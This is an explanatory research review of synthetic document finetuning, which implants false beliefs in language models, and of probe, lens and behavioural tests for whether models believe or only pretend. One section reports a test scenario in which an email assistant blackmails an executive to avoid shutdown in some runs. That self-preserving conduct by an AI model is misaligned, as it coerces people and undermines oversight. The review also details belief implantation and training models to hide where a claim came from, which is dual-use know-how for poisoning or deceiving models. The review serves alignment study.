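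SDF models passed this test for most claims, but not the most egregious ones. Their activations for the reference fact also came to resemble those for falsehoods, which suggests that the implanted claim had replaced that fact rather than existing alongside it.

The result is less clear when the assistant stated the claim in its own words instead of choosing a letter. In that format, the SDF models' scores were only moderate, and the unaltered model also scored high. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe transfers less well to such answers.

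### Why prompted models also pass

The prompted model also passed the standard probe for most claims, except the most egregious. Yet in the robustness tests, prompted models often gave up their claims after a warning or a few objections. A high probe score by itself therefore can't show that a model holds a claim more deeply than something it has just read.

A prompt may really change what a model believes, but only for one conversation. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If prompts can change beliefs this way, the probe's result for the prompted model may be correct, because the model's belief would be real but easy to reverse.

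Alternatively, the probe may detect which answer the model would endorse in its current context. In the DBpedia14 items, the model would nearly always give the true answer, so the training set barely separates the two properties. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers fit a probe on examples where the model complies with an instruction about what to answer. Such a probe can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, even though the truth is still linearly recoverable from the activations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites a related finding that when researchers explicitly tell models to deceive, probe predictions match the instructed output rather than the truth.

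Slocum and colleagues also took probe readings while a system prompt warned the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false. The warning lowered the prompted model's score more than the SDF model's, so readings under pressure separate the two methods better than readings in a neutral context. It remains unclear whether the warning changed the prompted model's belief or only the answer it was ready to give.

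Prompts do not always change a truth probe's readings. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted the same Llama model to play historical figures and measured its activations on falsehoods those people would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The model played the characters convincingly, but the probe readings hardly changed. The results probably differ partly because Slocum and colleagues used the most persuasive of 20 prompts arguing for one specific claim, whereas a character prompt gives the model a role and leaves it to infer what the character believes. The two groups also trained their probes on different layers and statements, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

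### The adversarial test

The standard probe shows whether an implanted claim looks more like a truth than a falsehood. Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which looks for anything in the activations that sets implanted falsehoods apart from truths. It has four steps:

1. Use SDF to implant 20 false facts and 20 true facts in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, with 40,000 documents for each fact.
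2. Add 20 facts that nobody has implanted, which makes 60 subjects in all.
3. Set one subject aside and fit a linear probe to the layer 15 activations for true and false statements about the other 59. The labels follow reality, so "450°F" counts as false even though the model has learned to say it.
4. Apply the probe to the subject that was set aside.

This probe is adversarial because it learns from other implanted falsehoods and can use any feature they share. Testing it on a new subject is essential because each activation in this model contains 4,096 numbers, enough for a probe to memorise the peculiarities of the subjects it was fitted on.

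The implanted truths stop the probe from succeeding just by detecting synthetic documents. As a simplified example, suppose each activation had only two coordinates, *x* for truth and *y* for traces of the training documents.

| Statement | Activation (x, y) | Probe that uses x | Probe that uses x − 2y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary falsehood | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
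| Implanted falsehood | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Implanted truth | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

A positive result means "true". The probe that uses only *x* labels the implanted falsehood true, as the standard probe often did. The probe in the last column labels it false, but only because it labels everything from synthetic documents false, including the implanted truth. When the training set includes implanted truths, that shortcut produces errors, so the fitted probe has to rely on some other difference.

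The adversarial probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, whichever method had implanted them. The exceptions were the most plausible SDF claims: all of those about events after the knowledge cutoff, and three of the five about events before it. Slocum and colleagues describe these as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge.

They then repeated the test without the implanted truths, so that the probe could also use traces of synthetic training. The probe now detected more of the claims about events before the cutoff, although it still mostly missed two of the five. It again missed all the claims about later events.

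The later events are weaker evidence for deep belief, because some of those claims were already plausible to the unaltered model and the probes might have missed them even without SDF. The three earlier events are stronger evidence because the model's original training data contradicted them. But there are only three, and the search used only linear probes at one layer, so a different layer or a nonlinear classifier might still reveal a difference.

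### Distinguishable without being disbelieved

A probe might separate implanted falsehoods from truths by how the model learned them, just as people can often tell a fact they learned at school from one they read yesterday without doubting either. The implanted truths control for features that all synthetic documents share, but not for features specific to documents about false claims. For example, documents that give 450°F as the right temperature might include more remarks about how surprising the figure is than documents about a true fact would.

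Slocum and colleagues looked for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions respond to a recognisable kind of text. The researchers fitted a difference-of-means probe on all 60 subjects, measured its alignment with each direction, and examined the 20 strongest alignments. In the table, a positive number means the feature pushes the probe towards "true".

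| Text that activates the feature | Alignment with the probe |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | −0.29 |
| Impossible "what if" scenarios | −0.26 |
| Traditional or cautious choices | 0.31 |
| Classification labels, especially "true" and "false" | 0.33 |
| Things that are statistically normal or socially typical | 0.34 |

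The false-claims feature is the best evidence that the model still represents some implanted claims as false. The conspiracy feature is more ambiguous. One implanted claim is that Western intelligence services faked the Berlin Wall, and text about that would resemble a conspiracy theory even if the model accepted the claim. The "what if" feature responds to questions such as how much helium would lift an elephant. If the model represents implanted claims similarly, it may be treating them as hypothetical rather than true.

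The features for normal and traditional things suggest that the probe may have learned to separate surprising text from unsurprising text, because the synthetic documents contain many more words for surprise than ordinary web text does. Slocum and colleagues note that this need not indicate disbelief.

The alignments don't show how much each feature mattered for a particular claim. If *d*ᵢ is a feature's direction and *a*ᵢ is how active the feature is, its contribution to the probe's output is

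aᵢ(w·dᵢ).

The ranking uses only *w*·*d*ᵢ, so the conspiracy feature, for example, could align strongly with the probe and still be inactive when the model reads about cakes. Comparing the activations *a*ᵢ for implanted falsehoods and implanted truths would show which features separate them.

### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also leave marks that have nothing to do with truth. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on narrow subjects. Of their 33 fine-tuned models, 20 had learned false facts through SDF. The researchers ran each pair of models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and calculated the average difference

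δ = h(after training) − h(before training)

at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer. The texts were unrelated to the training subject, but the differences still revealed it. For a small model trained on the false cake-baking facts, decoding δ into words gave "culinary". Adding a multiple of δ to the activations turned a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist into text about a cake-baking method.

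An AI agent that received these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that had 50 prompts but not the results succeeded in 39%.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training document is about baking, so a slight, constant bias towards baking helps a model predict them. When they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the unaltered model's values, all three models they tested became worse at predicting the synthetic documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

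This trace is a real difference from pretrained knowledge, since knowing the usual temperature for a cake does not make a model represent baking in the first words of every text. But the trace shows only the subject of the training, not whether the model treats the content as true. Training on 40,000 accurate documents about cakes would presumably leave a similar trace.

Mixing ordinary web documents into the training data mostly removed the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 on the five-point scale for identifying the training aim. Mixing sometimes also weakened the implanted belief, especially in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Slocum and colleagues used equal amounts in their main SDF models but, to save computation, added no web text for the adversarial test, so the model in that test may have carried stronger traces than the others. The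 implanted truths should have partly offset this, because they came from the same kind of training.

### Counting words for falsehood

A truth probe needs labelled examples, and what it detects depends on them. Sutradhar and Roger avoided this dependence by decoding the model's middle layers into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses a matrix *J*ₗ for each layer *l* that approximates how the layer's activation *h*ₗ affects the final vector. Multiplying *h*ₗ by *J*ₗ estimates that vector, which the model's output step converts into a ranking of tokens. The top tokens often name things that the model is processing but has not written.

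The researchers counted how many of the top ten tokens were words for falsehood. Their list had 15 English words, such as "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese ones, because the model, Qwen3-8B, uses both languages internally. They averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. The figures below come from the point where the model has just read a fact in its system prompt, before it writes anything.

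| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | True | 0.007 |
| Unaltered | False | 0.534 |
| SDF | False, implanted in this model | 0.006 |
| SDF | False, implanted in another model | 0.324 |

The unaltered model produced about one word for falsehood in every two ten-word lists when it read a false claim, and almost none when it read a true one. After SDF, the model produced as few for the implanted falsehood as for a true fact. The count was also close to zero in a model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to accept whatever facts its prompt supplied.

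Only part of the decrease was specific to the implanted claim. The count for falsehoods that an SDF model had not been trained on was about 40% lower than in the unaltered model. Training on one false fact seems to have made the models less sensitive to falsehood in general, which fits with other signs that SDF makes them more likely to treat invented things as real. The further fall from 0.324 to 0.006 depends on the particular claim.

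Fine-tuning might also have changed the activations so much that a lens fitted on the original model could no longer decode them. Sutradhar and Roger therefore fitted new lenses on the fine-tuned models, and the results stayed the same.

A low count still shows only that words for falsehood are absent, which is not direct evidence of belief. Anthropic, which developed the lens, reports that most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, does not involve the representations the lens reveals. A model could therefore recall "450°F" without its view of the claim appearing in the lens. The unaltered model's high count shows that the lens can detect a conflict between a prompt and what the model knows. After SDF that conflict no longer appears, perhaps because the model accepts the claim or because thousands of documents have made the claim too familiar to trigger a reaction.

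Models with lower counts kept asserting false facts more often, but this relationship did not hold consistently between facts within a model. On 80 false facts, the unaltered model had the highest counts and kept asserting the fact after two rebuttals in only 0.6% of conversations. Two models trained to accept facts from the prompt had low counts and kept asserting the facts in 47% and 55% of conversations. One of these models was more likely to keep asserting facts with lower counts (rank correlation −0.37). In the other, the count did not predict which facts the model would keep asserting (rank correlation 0.03).

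### From resemblance to belief

To infer belief from a probe reading, researchers must assume that the probe responds to truth as the model represents it, and that it still does after someone implants a claim. They must also assume that a claim with the same reading as known facts plays the same role in the model's reasoning as those facts do.

Some evidence supports the assumption about truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes fitted on simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B and found that they also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or". The probes must therefore detect something more general than the wording of the training examples. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction separating falsehoods a character would accept from those the character would reject was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so their probe was not simply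 detecting what the character would say.

But a probe could track several properties that usually accompany truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in their training data. SDF changes this consistency by adding tens of thousands of documents on one side of a question. But frequency in training can't be the whole explanation, because the prompted model passes the standard probe without any new training. Plausibility may also contribute, since the invented dwarf planet had a high reading before any training on it. The features for normal and traditional things suggest that at least the adversarial probe is sensitive to how typical a claim is.

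Researchers could separate these properties by testing the probe on statements for which they differ. These could include common misconceptions, such as that people use only 10% of their brains, which appear often in text but are false, and surprising truths, such as that bananas are botanically berries, which are less typical. If the probe classified both kinds correctly in the unaltered model, then its classifying an implanted claim as true would be better evidence that the model represents the claim as true. If it misclassified either kind, the same result might mean only that the claim had become familiar or had stopped seeming odd.

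Whether a probe stays valid after training also needs checking. Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. This training rotated the truth direction in Llama 3.3 70B by about 55 degrees (a cosine of 0.58). They therefore fitted a new probe on each fine-tuned model, and Slocum and colleagues also fitted theirs on the edited model. Fitting the probe after training keeps it accurate on ordinary facts but can't guarantee accuracy on the implanted claim. Checking that directly would require already knowing whether the model believes the claim.

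Even a valid probe reading may be a poor guide to what the model does with a claim. For Sturgeon and colleagues' historical characters, a statement's probe score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it when challenged. The model defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above, so it still failed to defend most statements with fairly high scores.

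SDF models give up the egregious claims more readily under scrutiny, and the standard probe is also less likely to classify those claims as true. The probe was fitted on claims about airlines, artists and plants, not on any model's answers about cakes or gravity, so its agreement with the models' behaviour is some independent evidence that SDF implants the least plausible claims less deeply.

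## Telling belief from pretence

A language model might act as if it believed a claim without believing it. An actor playing a baker who insists on baking cakes at 450°F can write the recipe, program the oven and win an argument about the temperature, while knowing that cakes bake at 350°F. This is an objection to every behavioural criterion for belief, because a model that pretended well enough would pass all the tests.

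Lucassen (2025), in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, tested the objection experimentally. Lucassen trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 synthetic documents about the false claim that honey spoils quickly because it contains so much sugar. The model then took four tests introduced by Wang and colleagues: two kinds of multiple-choice question, open questions, and a request to think through the true and false versions and choose one. For comparison, Lucassen gave an unaltered copy of the model a system prompt telling it to pretend that the claim was true. The pretending model scored 100% on all four tests, and the trained model scored lower on each.

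A model may also start pretending without an explicit instruction. When Lucassen only stated the honey claim in the system prompt, the unaltered model did well only on the easiest multiple-choice test. Lucassen then added ten examples of answers that accepted absurd premises, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior. With these added, the model again beat the trained one on all four tests, probably because the examples showed it that it should play along. Synthetic documents might likewise teach a model what it is supposed to say.

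Lucassen considers a reply based on pregnancy tests. Someone can fool a pregnancy test by adding hormones to the sample, but it is still a good test for people who use it as intended. Likewise, questions about honey may reveal what an ordinary model believes, even though they fail when a model is told to pretend. Lucassen accepts this for models that nobody has tampered with. But researchers also use the tests to choose between ways of implanting beliefs, and a method that worked by inducing pretence would score well and be kept.

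### The argument that SDF models are not pretending

A better reply looks for situations in which a pretender and a believer should behave differently. It has three premises:

1. A model that is pretending still has the reference fact available, and it returns to that fact when it has a good enough reason to drop the act.
2. A request to say what is really so gives it such a reason, and so does the prospect that a false answer will hurt someone.
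3. SDF models mostly keep to the implanted claim in both situations.

If all three premises are true, SDF models are mostly not pretending. The second premise is the most doubtful, because a model might keep pretending even when asked a sincere or dangerous question. Researchers can check this by telling an unaltered model to pretend and seeing what makes it stop.

### Asking a pretender for the truth

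Slocum and colleagues gave Llama the universe context and told it to answer every question as if the false facts in it were true. The model did well on open and multiple-choice questions, but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. SDF models lost little belief under similar instructions. This difference supports the argument, because the prompted Llama was known to be pretending.

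Lucassen got a different result with the same model. The pretender still scored at or near 100% when the prompt added that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, and when the prompt supplied the true fact.

The wording of the instructions probably explains much of the difference. Telling a model that it has been trained on something false doesn't cancel an instruction to pretend. Asking it to scrutinise its reasoning, or to say what it actually believes, comes closer to doing so. The two experiments also used different claims, so the wording may not be the only cause. This kind of test can reveal pretence only if the model treats the question as permission to stop pretending.

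That creates a problem for the comparison with SDF, because a trained pretence could survive questions that end a prompted one. A model prompted to pretend has an explicit instruction in its context, so it can easily tell which answers are part of the act. If SDF had instead taught a model a habit of playing along, there would be no visible instruction for the new request to cancel, and the model might not recognise the habit as an act.

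### When the false answer would do harm

The harm test uses a model's goal of avoiding harm to tell belief from pretence. If a model answers "450°F", it may believe the claim and want to help, or it may believe 350°F and want to play along. Smith and colleagues describe this in terms of beliefs, desires and actions: the action is known, but the belief and the desire are uncertain. Developers train chat models to avoid causing harm, so researchers can create a situation in which playing along would be harmful. A model that is pretending should then give the true answer, while one that believes the false answer faces no conflict, because that answer seems safe to it.

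Slocum and colleagues put models in scenarios where the false answer would do real damage. The model told to pretend gave far fewer answers consistent with the false claim than the SDF models did, although it had scored high on the ordinary tests. The gap appeared for subtle claims and for events before the knowledge cutoff. They report no gap for the egregious claims, so the result is little help in telling belief from pretence for claims like the one about cakes.

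Lucassen's own trial of the idea was less successful. The implanted claim was that bleach is a good sports drink because it replaces electrolytes lost in sweat. The test questions came from imaginary users about to drink it, and Lucassen had to make the danger very plain, because Llama would keep up the pretence if the bleach was diluted. No method produced many answers that fitted the claim. The pretending model had the highest rate, at 20%, so it gave dangerous answers more often than the model trained with SDF.

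Lucassen's main guess was that the model had not had enough training. A reader of the post pointed out that the model also scored very low on ordinary open questions about the claim, which suggests that it had barely learned the claim. The choice of claim is another difficulty, because safety training may have made the model refuse automatically whenever someone mentions drinking bleach, even if it believed the claim. A low score would then be weak evidence about whether the model was pretending.

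The same reader suggested using claims that are harmless unless combined with something else. For example, researchers could implant the claim that uranium is lighter than air, then ask whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. Nothing in the claim would trigger a refusal, and the model would have to use its beliefs about uranium to work out the danger.

Models do not always put avoiding harm ahead of role-play, either. Lucassen gave DeepSeek's model R1 a long prompt that other researchers had written for Anthropic's model Claude. R1 reasoned partly as itself and partly about what Claude would do, and complied with the harmful request. It still complied when the prompt labelled the scenario as fiction, and its reasoning mentioned the fictional setting. A harmful answer is therefore weak evidence of belief by itself. It is stronger evidence when the same base model,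 told to pretend, gives the safe answer to the same question, which is the comparison Slocum and colleagues made.

### Training framed as pretence

If SDF taught models to pretend, openly training a model to pretend might have much the same effect. Slocum and colleagues tested this by training models on generated conversations that supported the false claims. Each conversation began with a system prompt that gave the universe context, labelled it false, and instructed the model to pretend the facts were true. When they removed this prompt for the tests, the trained models no longer gave answers that fitted the claims in any plausibility category.

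Simply labelling the training text as false had much weaker effects, so the instruction to pretend seems to matter. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changes whichever part of the model is producing the text at the time. When the model is playing a role, training changes the role and leaves the model's ordinary truthful character the same. On this explanation, ordinary SDF must work differently, because its effects appear when the model answers as itself.

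The result may have a simpler explanation. The system prompt already contained the false facts, so the model could predict the assistant's answers by copying from it. Training would then do little to store the facts in the weights, whether or not the prompt told the model to pretend. A useful control would present the same universe context in the system prompt as true. If the belief still disappeared when researchers removed the prompt, the word "pretend" would not be needed to explain the result.

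Framing the training as pretence was also less effective at preventing belief in documents than in conversations. When Slocum and colleagues placed a similar instruction at the top of each synthetic document, it eliminated belief in egregious claims and substantially reduced scores on the Context Comparison test, but did not fully prevent implantation of the other claims. They suggest that models may be less critical of text that looks like pretraining data. Adopting a role might also be harder for a model in a document because there is no assistant to play it.

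### A model trained to accept any fact

The hardest case for these arguments is a method that Sutradhar and Roger call prompt-conditioned SDF. Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for each set of false facts. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would treat any fact inside a "facts tag" in its system prompt as something it already knew, rather than role-play a model that believed the fact.

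They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, from astronomy to video games. Their main model, a version of Qwen3-8B, was trained on roughly 1,000 of these, with up to 500 documents for each. Each training example consisted of the fact in its tag, followed by a document written as if the fact were true. As in ordinary SDF, the loss did not cover the tag.

Training on documents alone was not enough, because the model often gave false answers with no tag present, at a rate of 0.56 for the best-behaved version. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, and trained the model to answer them as the original model would. They also put true facts in some of the tags, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood.

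Their belief rate differs from the one Slocum and colleagues use. An answer counts only if the model acts on the fact and never names the tag or the system prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. "The provided facts say that cakes bake at 450°F" fails, while "I remember that cakes bake at 450°F" passes. The rule made a large difference for the unaltered model. In one test, the model acted on the tagged fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without naming the source.

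On simple questions about facts that had not appeared in training, the belief rate rose with the number of facts that had.

| Model | Belief rate on unseen facts |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.09 |
| Trained on 100 facts | 0.65 |
| Trained on 10,000 facts | 0.86 |

Most of the rise came from the first 100 training facts. Between the last two rows, each tenfold increase in training facts added about 0.1. The training facts can't have supplied evidence for the unseen ones, so the model must have learned a general way of treating whatever the tag contains. It could have learned to believe it, or to pretend to believe it without saying so.

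The scoring rule can't distinguish disbelieving a claim from believing it and naming its source, which people often do. Someone who has just read in a memo that the office closes early may say "the memo says we close at three" and plan the afternoon around it. For events after the knowledge cutoff, prompt-conditioned models did worse than ordinary SDF models on every test. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the prompt-conditioned models had no earlier knowledge of these events and credited the prompt. Crediting the prompt accurately reports where the information came from and need not be a sign of disbelief.

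The rule is also difficult to apply. One published answer that passed involved the false claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015. The user had asked for a calculation "based on this account", and the model wrote in its reasoning that Python was created in 2015 "as per the given account", then checked for other information before answering. The judge counted this as belief expressed without naming a source, though the model was at least partly following a premise in the question.

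The difference was clearer in the rebuttal tests, where the prompt-conditioned model resisted rebuttal less well than ordinary SDF models did. This suggests, by the first premise of the argument against pretence, that the reference fact remained more available to the prompt-conditioned model than to the others.

The result was even less favourable for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on about 90% of unseen facts, but the rate at which it did so without naming the source never exceeded 20%. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the tag. They expect stronger models to have firmer prior knowledge and to notice conflicts more easily, which could make this method harder to extend.

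### Rewarding the model for not naming its source

To stop the model from mentioning the tag, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is trained to make the rewarded ones more likely. The reward was 1 if the model acted as though the fact were true and never named its source, and 0 otherwise. A judge read the whole response, including the reasoning. The training again included ordinary requests, where the model was rewarded for matching the original model's answers.

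The model then named the prompt less often, even on kinds of question not used in this training. The effect also extended to false claims from two public datasets. Before the reinforcement learning, the belief rate on these claims was about 0.55 for the Qwen and Llama models. Afterwards, the rates for three model families ranged from 0.74 to 1.00.

These gains are hard to interpret because the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief. A model can earn it by coming to treat the fact as its own knowledge, or by treating the fact as an instruction and no longer mentioning it. The strength of the test as evidence depends on the ratio

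Pr(pass | belief) / Pr(pass | pretence).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that believers pass 90% of the time and pretenders 10%. The ratio of these rates is 9, so someone who began with even odds should be 90% confident that a model that passes is a believer. Now suppose that training rewards passing until believers pass 95% of the time and pretenders 85%. Both rates have risen, but their ratio has fallen to about 1.1, so a pass is much weaker evidence of belief and the same person should be only 53% confident.

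In some of Sutradhar and Roger's early runs, the scores did not reliably measure belief. At a higher learning rate, the belief rate reached 1.0, but the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing on every response. In another run, 17% of the rewarded responses did not express genuine belief. With an earlier reward that gave some credit for referring to the prompt indirectly, the belief rate reached 0.95, but 78% to 93% of the answers that accepted the fact also cited the prompt.

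The final version of the training could have the same flaw. Apart from the Jacobian-lens reading, the tests least like what the training rewarded give some evidence on this. After reinforcement learning, the model held on to false facts somewhat more often when users pushed back, but did slightly worse on questions that took the true fact for granted. If its belief had really increased, both results should have improved.

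They also tried the method on the kind of problem it was meant for, making a model believe that a test scenario is real. In the scenario, an email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down, and it could blackmail him over an affair. The reinforcement-trained version of Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed him in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact, and in 8 of 120 when the tag stated that the deployment was real. This difference is too small to show an effect in either direction. The model rarely called the scenario a test even without the added fact, so there was little suspicion to remove. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believed the fact.

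Ordinary SDF is less exposed to this problem because its training rewards a model only for predicting documents, not for passing belief tests. Some exposure remains, because Slocum and colleagues used their tests to choose the best version of each method. But choosing among a few versions optimizes for passing the tests much less strongly than rewarding thousands of answers does.

### Whether behaviour can settle the question

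Smith and colleagues doubt that tests like these can determine what current models believe. Models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part, and it is hard to tell when they are doing this. In one of their examples, a prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK casts the model as a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and professional calm. The model seemed to be writing fiction, in which case it was not trying to deceive anyone.

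Models that had answered MASK prompts were then told, "You can stop roleplaying now", and asked about themselves. Gemini nearly always returned to its real identity, which it rarely did after the Qwen prompt. The models also generally rated the Qwen prompt as more plausible in real use, so plausibility may affect whether a model accepts a description or performs it.

But the follow-up question doesn't show what the model believed beforehand. Telling a model to stop role-playing may itself make it consider whether it was playing a role. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a model that would readily drop an act if prompted already disbelieves what it says before the prompt.

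Researchers interrogating a model can usually test what it believes by asking in several ways and checking that the answers agree. But a model that is keeping up a deception will also answer consistently, so they have to infer its belief from how it behaves in other contexts. This assumes that the belief is the same in those contexts, which may be false. Smith and colleagues think SDF beliefs are open to the same doubts, and that a belief's stability across contexts probably depends more on its content than on how it entered the model. Their view fits the finding that the same training leaves beliefs in egregious claims much less stable than beliefs in plausible ones.

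This is a reason for caution about individual results, but some explanations are still better than others. Explaining an SDF model's behaviour as pretence requires assuming that the model keeps pretending when asked for its real view, when the false answer would hurt someone, and when no prompt tells it to pretend. For the plausible claims, belief predicts the same behaviour with fewer assumptions.

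### A pretence that never ends

Suppose a model is pretending that cakes bake at 450°F, but nothing would ever make it stop. Whether this differs from belief depends on the account of belief. If having a belief means that others can predict one's behaviour by assuming one has it, the model believes the claim, because belief and permanent pretence lead to the same predictions. A dispositional account gives the same result as long as the pretence covers every disposition, including what the model would infer and what would surprise it.

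On a representational account, belief and pretence could still differ. The model might represent 350°F as the true temperature and produce "450°F" only because a separate process replaces the answer. Researchers could look for this by altering the representation of 350°F and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If it never did, the representation would play no part in anything the model does, so it would not count as a belief, which must be available for inference and planning.

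A sceptic could also say that a model only pretends to believe ordinary facts, such as that Paris is in France, because developers train chat models to play a helpful and honest assistant. If an implanted claim is as stable and as widely used as those facts, calling only the implanted claim a pretence requires further evidence of a difference.

We can observe only that a pretence has not ended under the conditions tried so far. The Muscovite who privately thought Stalin's purges were wrong may have gone years without showing it, but would have spoken differently to a trusted friend. The model trained on the inverse cube law dropped that claim much more easily, after only a request to find the error in a text. A model that has kept a claim through every existing test may still drop it in a longer task or after further training.

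## How prior plausibility and disclaimers affect implantation

SDF uses the same procedure for every claim, but the results differ widely, and much of the difference depends on how plausible the claim was to the model before training. A model may retain a false story about a golfer yet reject a false law of gravity as soon as someone asks it to find the mistake.

### Measuring a claim's prior

Slocum and colleagues measured this prior plausibility in two ways, both using the unaltered model. In one, they asked the model to rate each claim from 1 (impossible) through 5 (false but conceivable) to 10 (true). In the other, they gave it questions with two options, one fitting the implanted claim and one fitting the reference fact, and recorded the probability of each option. If P(Fᵢ) and P(Rᵢ) are these probabilities for question *i*, the prior over *n* questions can be written as

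x = (1/n) Σᵢ ln [P(Fᵢ) / (P(Fᵢ) + P(Rᵢ))].

Dividing by the sum removes any probability the model assigns to other tokens. If the model assigns "450°F" a probability of 0.02 and "350°F" a probability of 0.78, the normalised probability of the false option is 0.025 and its logarithm is about −3.7. If the model assigns the same probability to a false claim and the truth, the false claim scores about −0.7.

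On most measures, this prior accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked across the 24 claims in the main comparison (r² near 0.6). The model's own plausibility ratings were a much weaker predictor, so they are a poor substitute for the probabilities it assigns.

The correlation of 0.6 is with belief after training, not with how much training changed belief. The unaltered model already rated some claims about recent events as likely, so part of the correlation may reflect belief that existed before training. A stricter test would predict the increase in belief rate for each claim.

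Larger models do not seem to resist implantation better than smaller ones, at least in the range of sizes tested, even though they have usually learned the reference fact more thoroughly. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed them as strongly as the smaller ones or more so. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which the team trained on conversations, the largest model also showed the strongest belief.

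### The same pattern in weight editing

An earlier study, *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu, 2024), found a similar relationship for edits to single facts. It defined a claim's "perplexingness" as the negative logarithm of the new answer's probability before the edit, and measured the edit's failure as the same quantity afterwards. On 2,000 CounterFact claims, the two were positively correlated for all twelve combinations of three older models and four methods, though the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.64. The probability of the original answer, which reflects how firmly the model held the old claim, was not significantly related to success.

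Another set of claims came in pairs at two levels of abstraction. "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog" misclassifies one breed, while "a cat is a kind of plant" misclassifies a much broader category. The models assigned lower probability to the more abstract claims. The table gives the correlation between perplexingness and failure on these pairs.

| Model | Fine-tuning one layer | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
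|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| GPT-J | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

The new answer's prior probability predicted the outcome of fine-tuning much better than the outcome of ROME. This makes sense because ROME optimises directly for the new answer, however improbable it was. Ge and colleagues measured only the probability of the edited answer, so ROME's low correlations show that it can force an implausible answer, but not that the model then uses it.

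### Why an improbable claim can change more and still end up weaker

Two other results seem to conflict with this pattern. In the probe experiments reported in *what happens when you train models on false facts*, the lowest initial readings for statements related to the implanted claims rose most and the highest fell most, so an extreme reading did not protect a belief from change. The rank correlation between the initial reading and the shift averaged −0.67 for likely consequences of the claims and −0.39 for their negations. Unrelated statements showed no such trend, so measurement noise is unlikely to explain all of the effect.

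Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) also found, in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, that surprising text changes a model more. They trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each ending in one of twelve keywords. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model wrote that polluted water is often muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". The less probable the keyword was in its text before training, the more its probability rose in unrelated sentences on the same theme. Most of this spillover occurred when the initial probability was below about one in a thousand. Each keyword appeared in 110 different texts, so the effect was not due to some words being rarer than others.

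The training objective helps to explain both results. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, training raises the model's score for that token in proportion to 1 − *p*, so improbable claims produce larger updates. The factor is 0.99 when *p* is 0.01 and only 0.1 when *p* is 0.9.

However, a large change does not imply a strong final belief. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe reading for the cake claim rose about four times as much as the one for the dwarf planet but finished much lower.

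A simple model of belief revision behaves in the same way. Suppose that the documents supply a fixed amount of evidence *E*, which adds to the log-odds of the claim:

logit P(after) = logit P(before) + E.

With *E* = 8, a claim that starts at 40% rises to almost 100%, and one that starts at 0.1% rises to about 75%. The second claim rises by more percentage points but ends up less certain. A language model may not calculate anything like this, but the equation shows why the prior can still matter after a lot of training. It also implies that more evidence should compensate for a lower prior.

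### How much text a claim needs

That prediction is broadly right. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged after 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, models gave the implanted answer to most direct questions about subtle claims and about events before the knowledge cutoff. With more documents, belief in egregious claims kept growing, and so did scores on the harder Context Comparison test.

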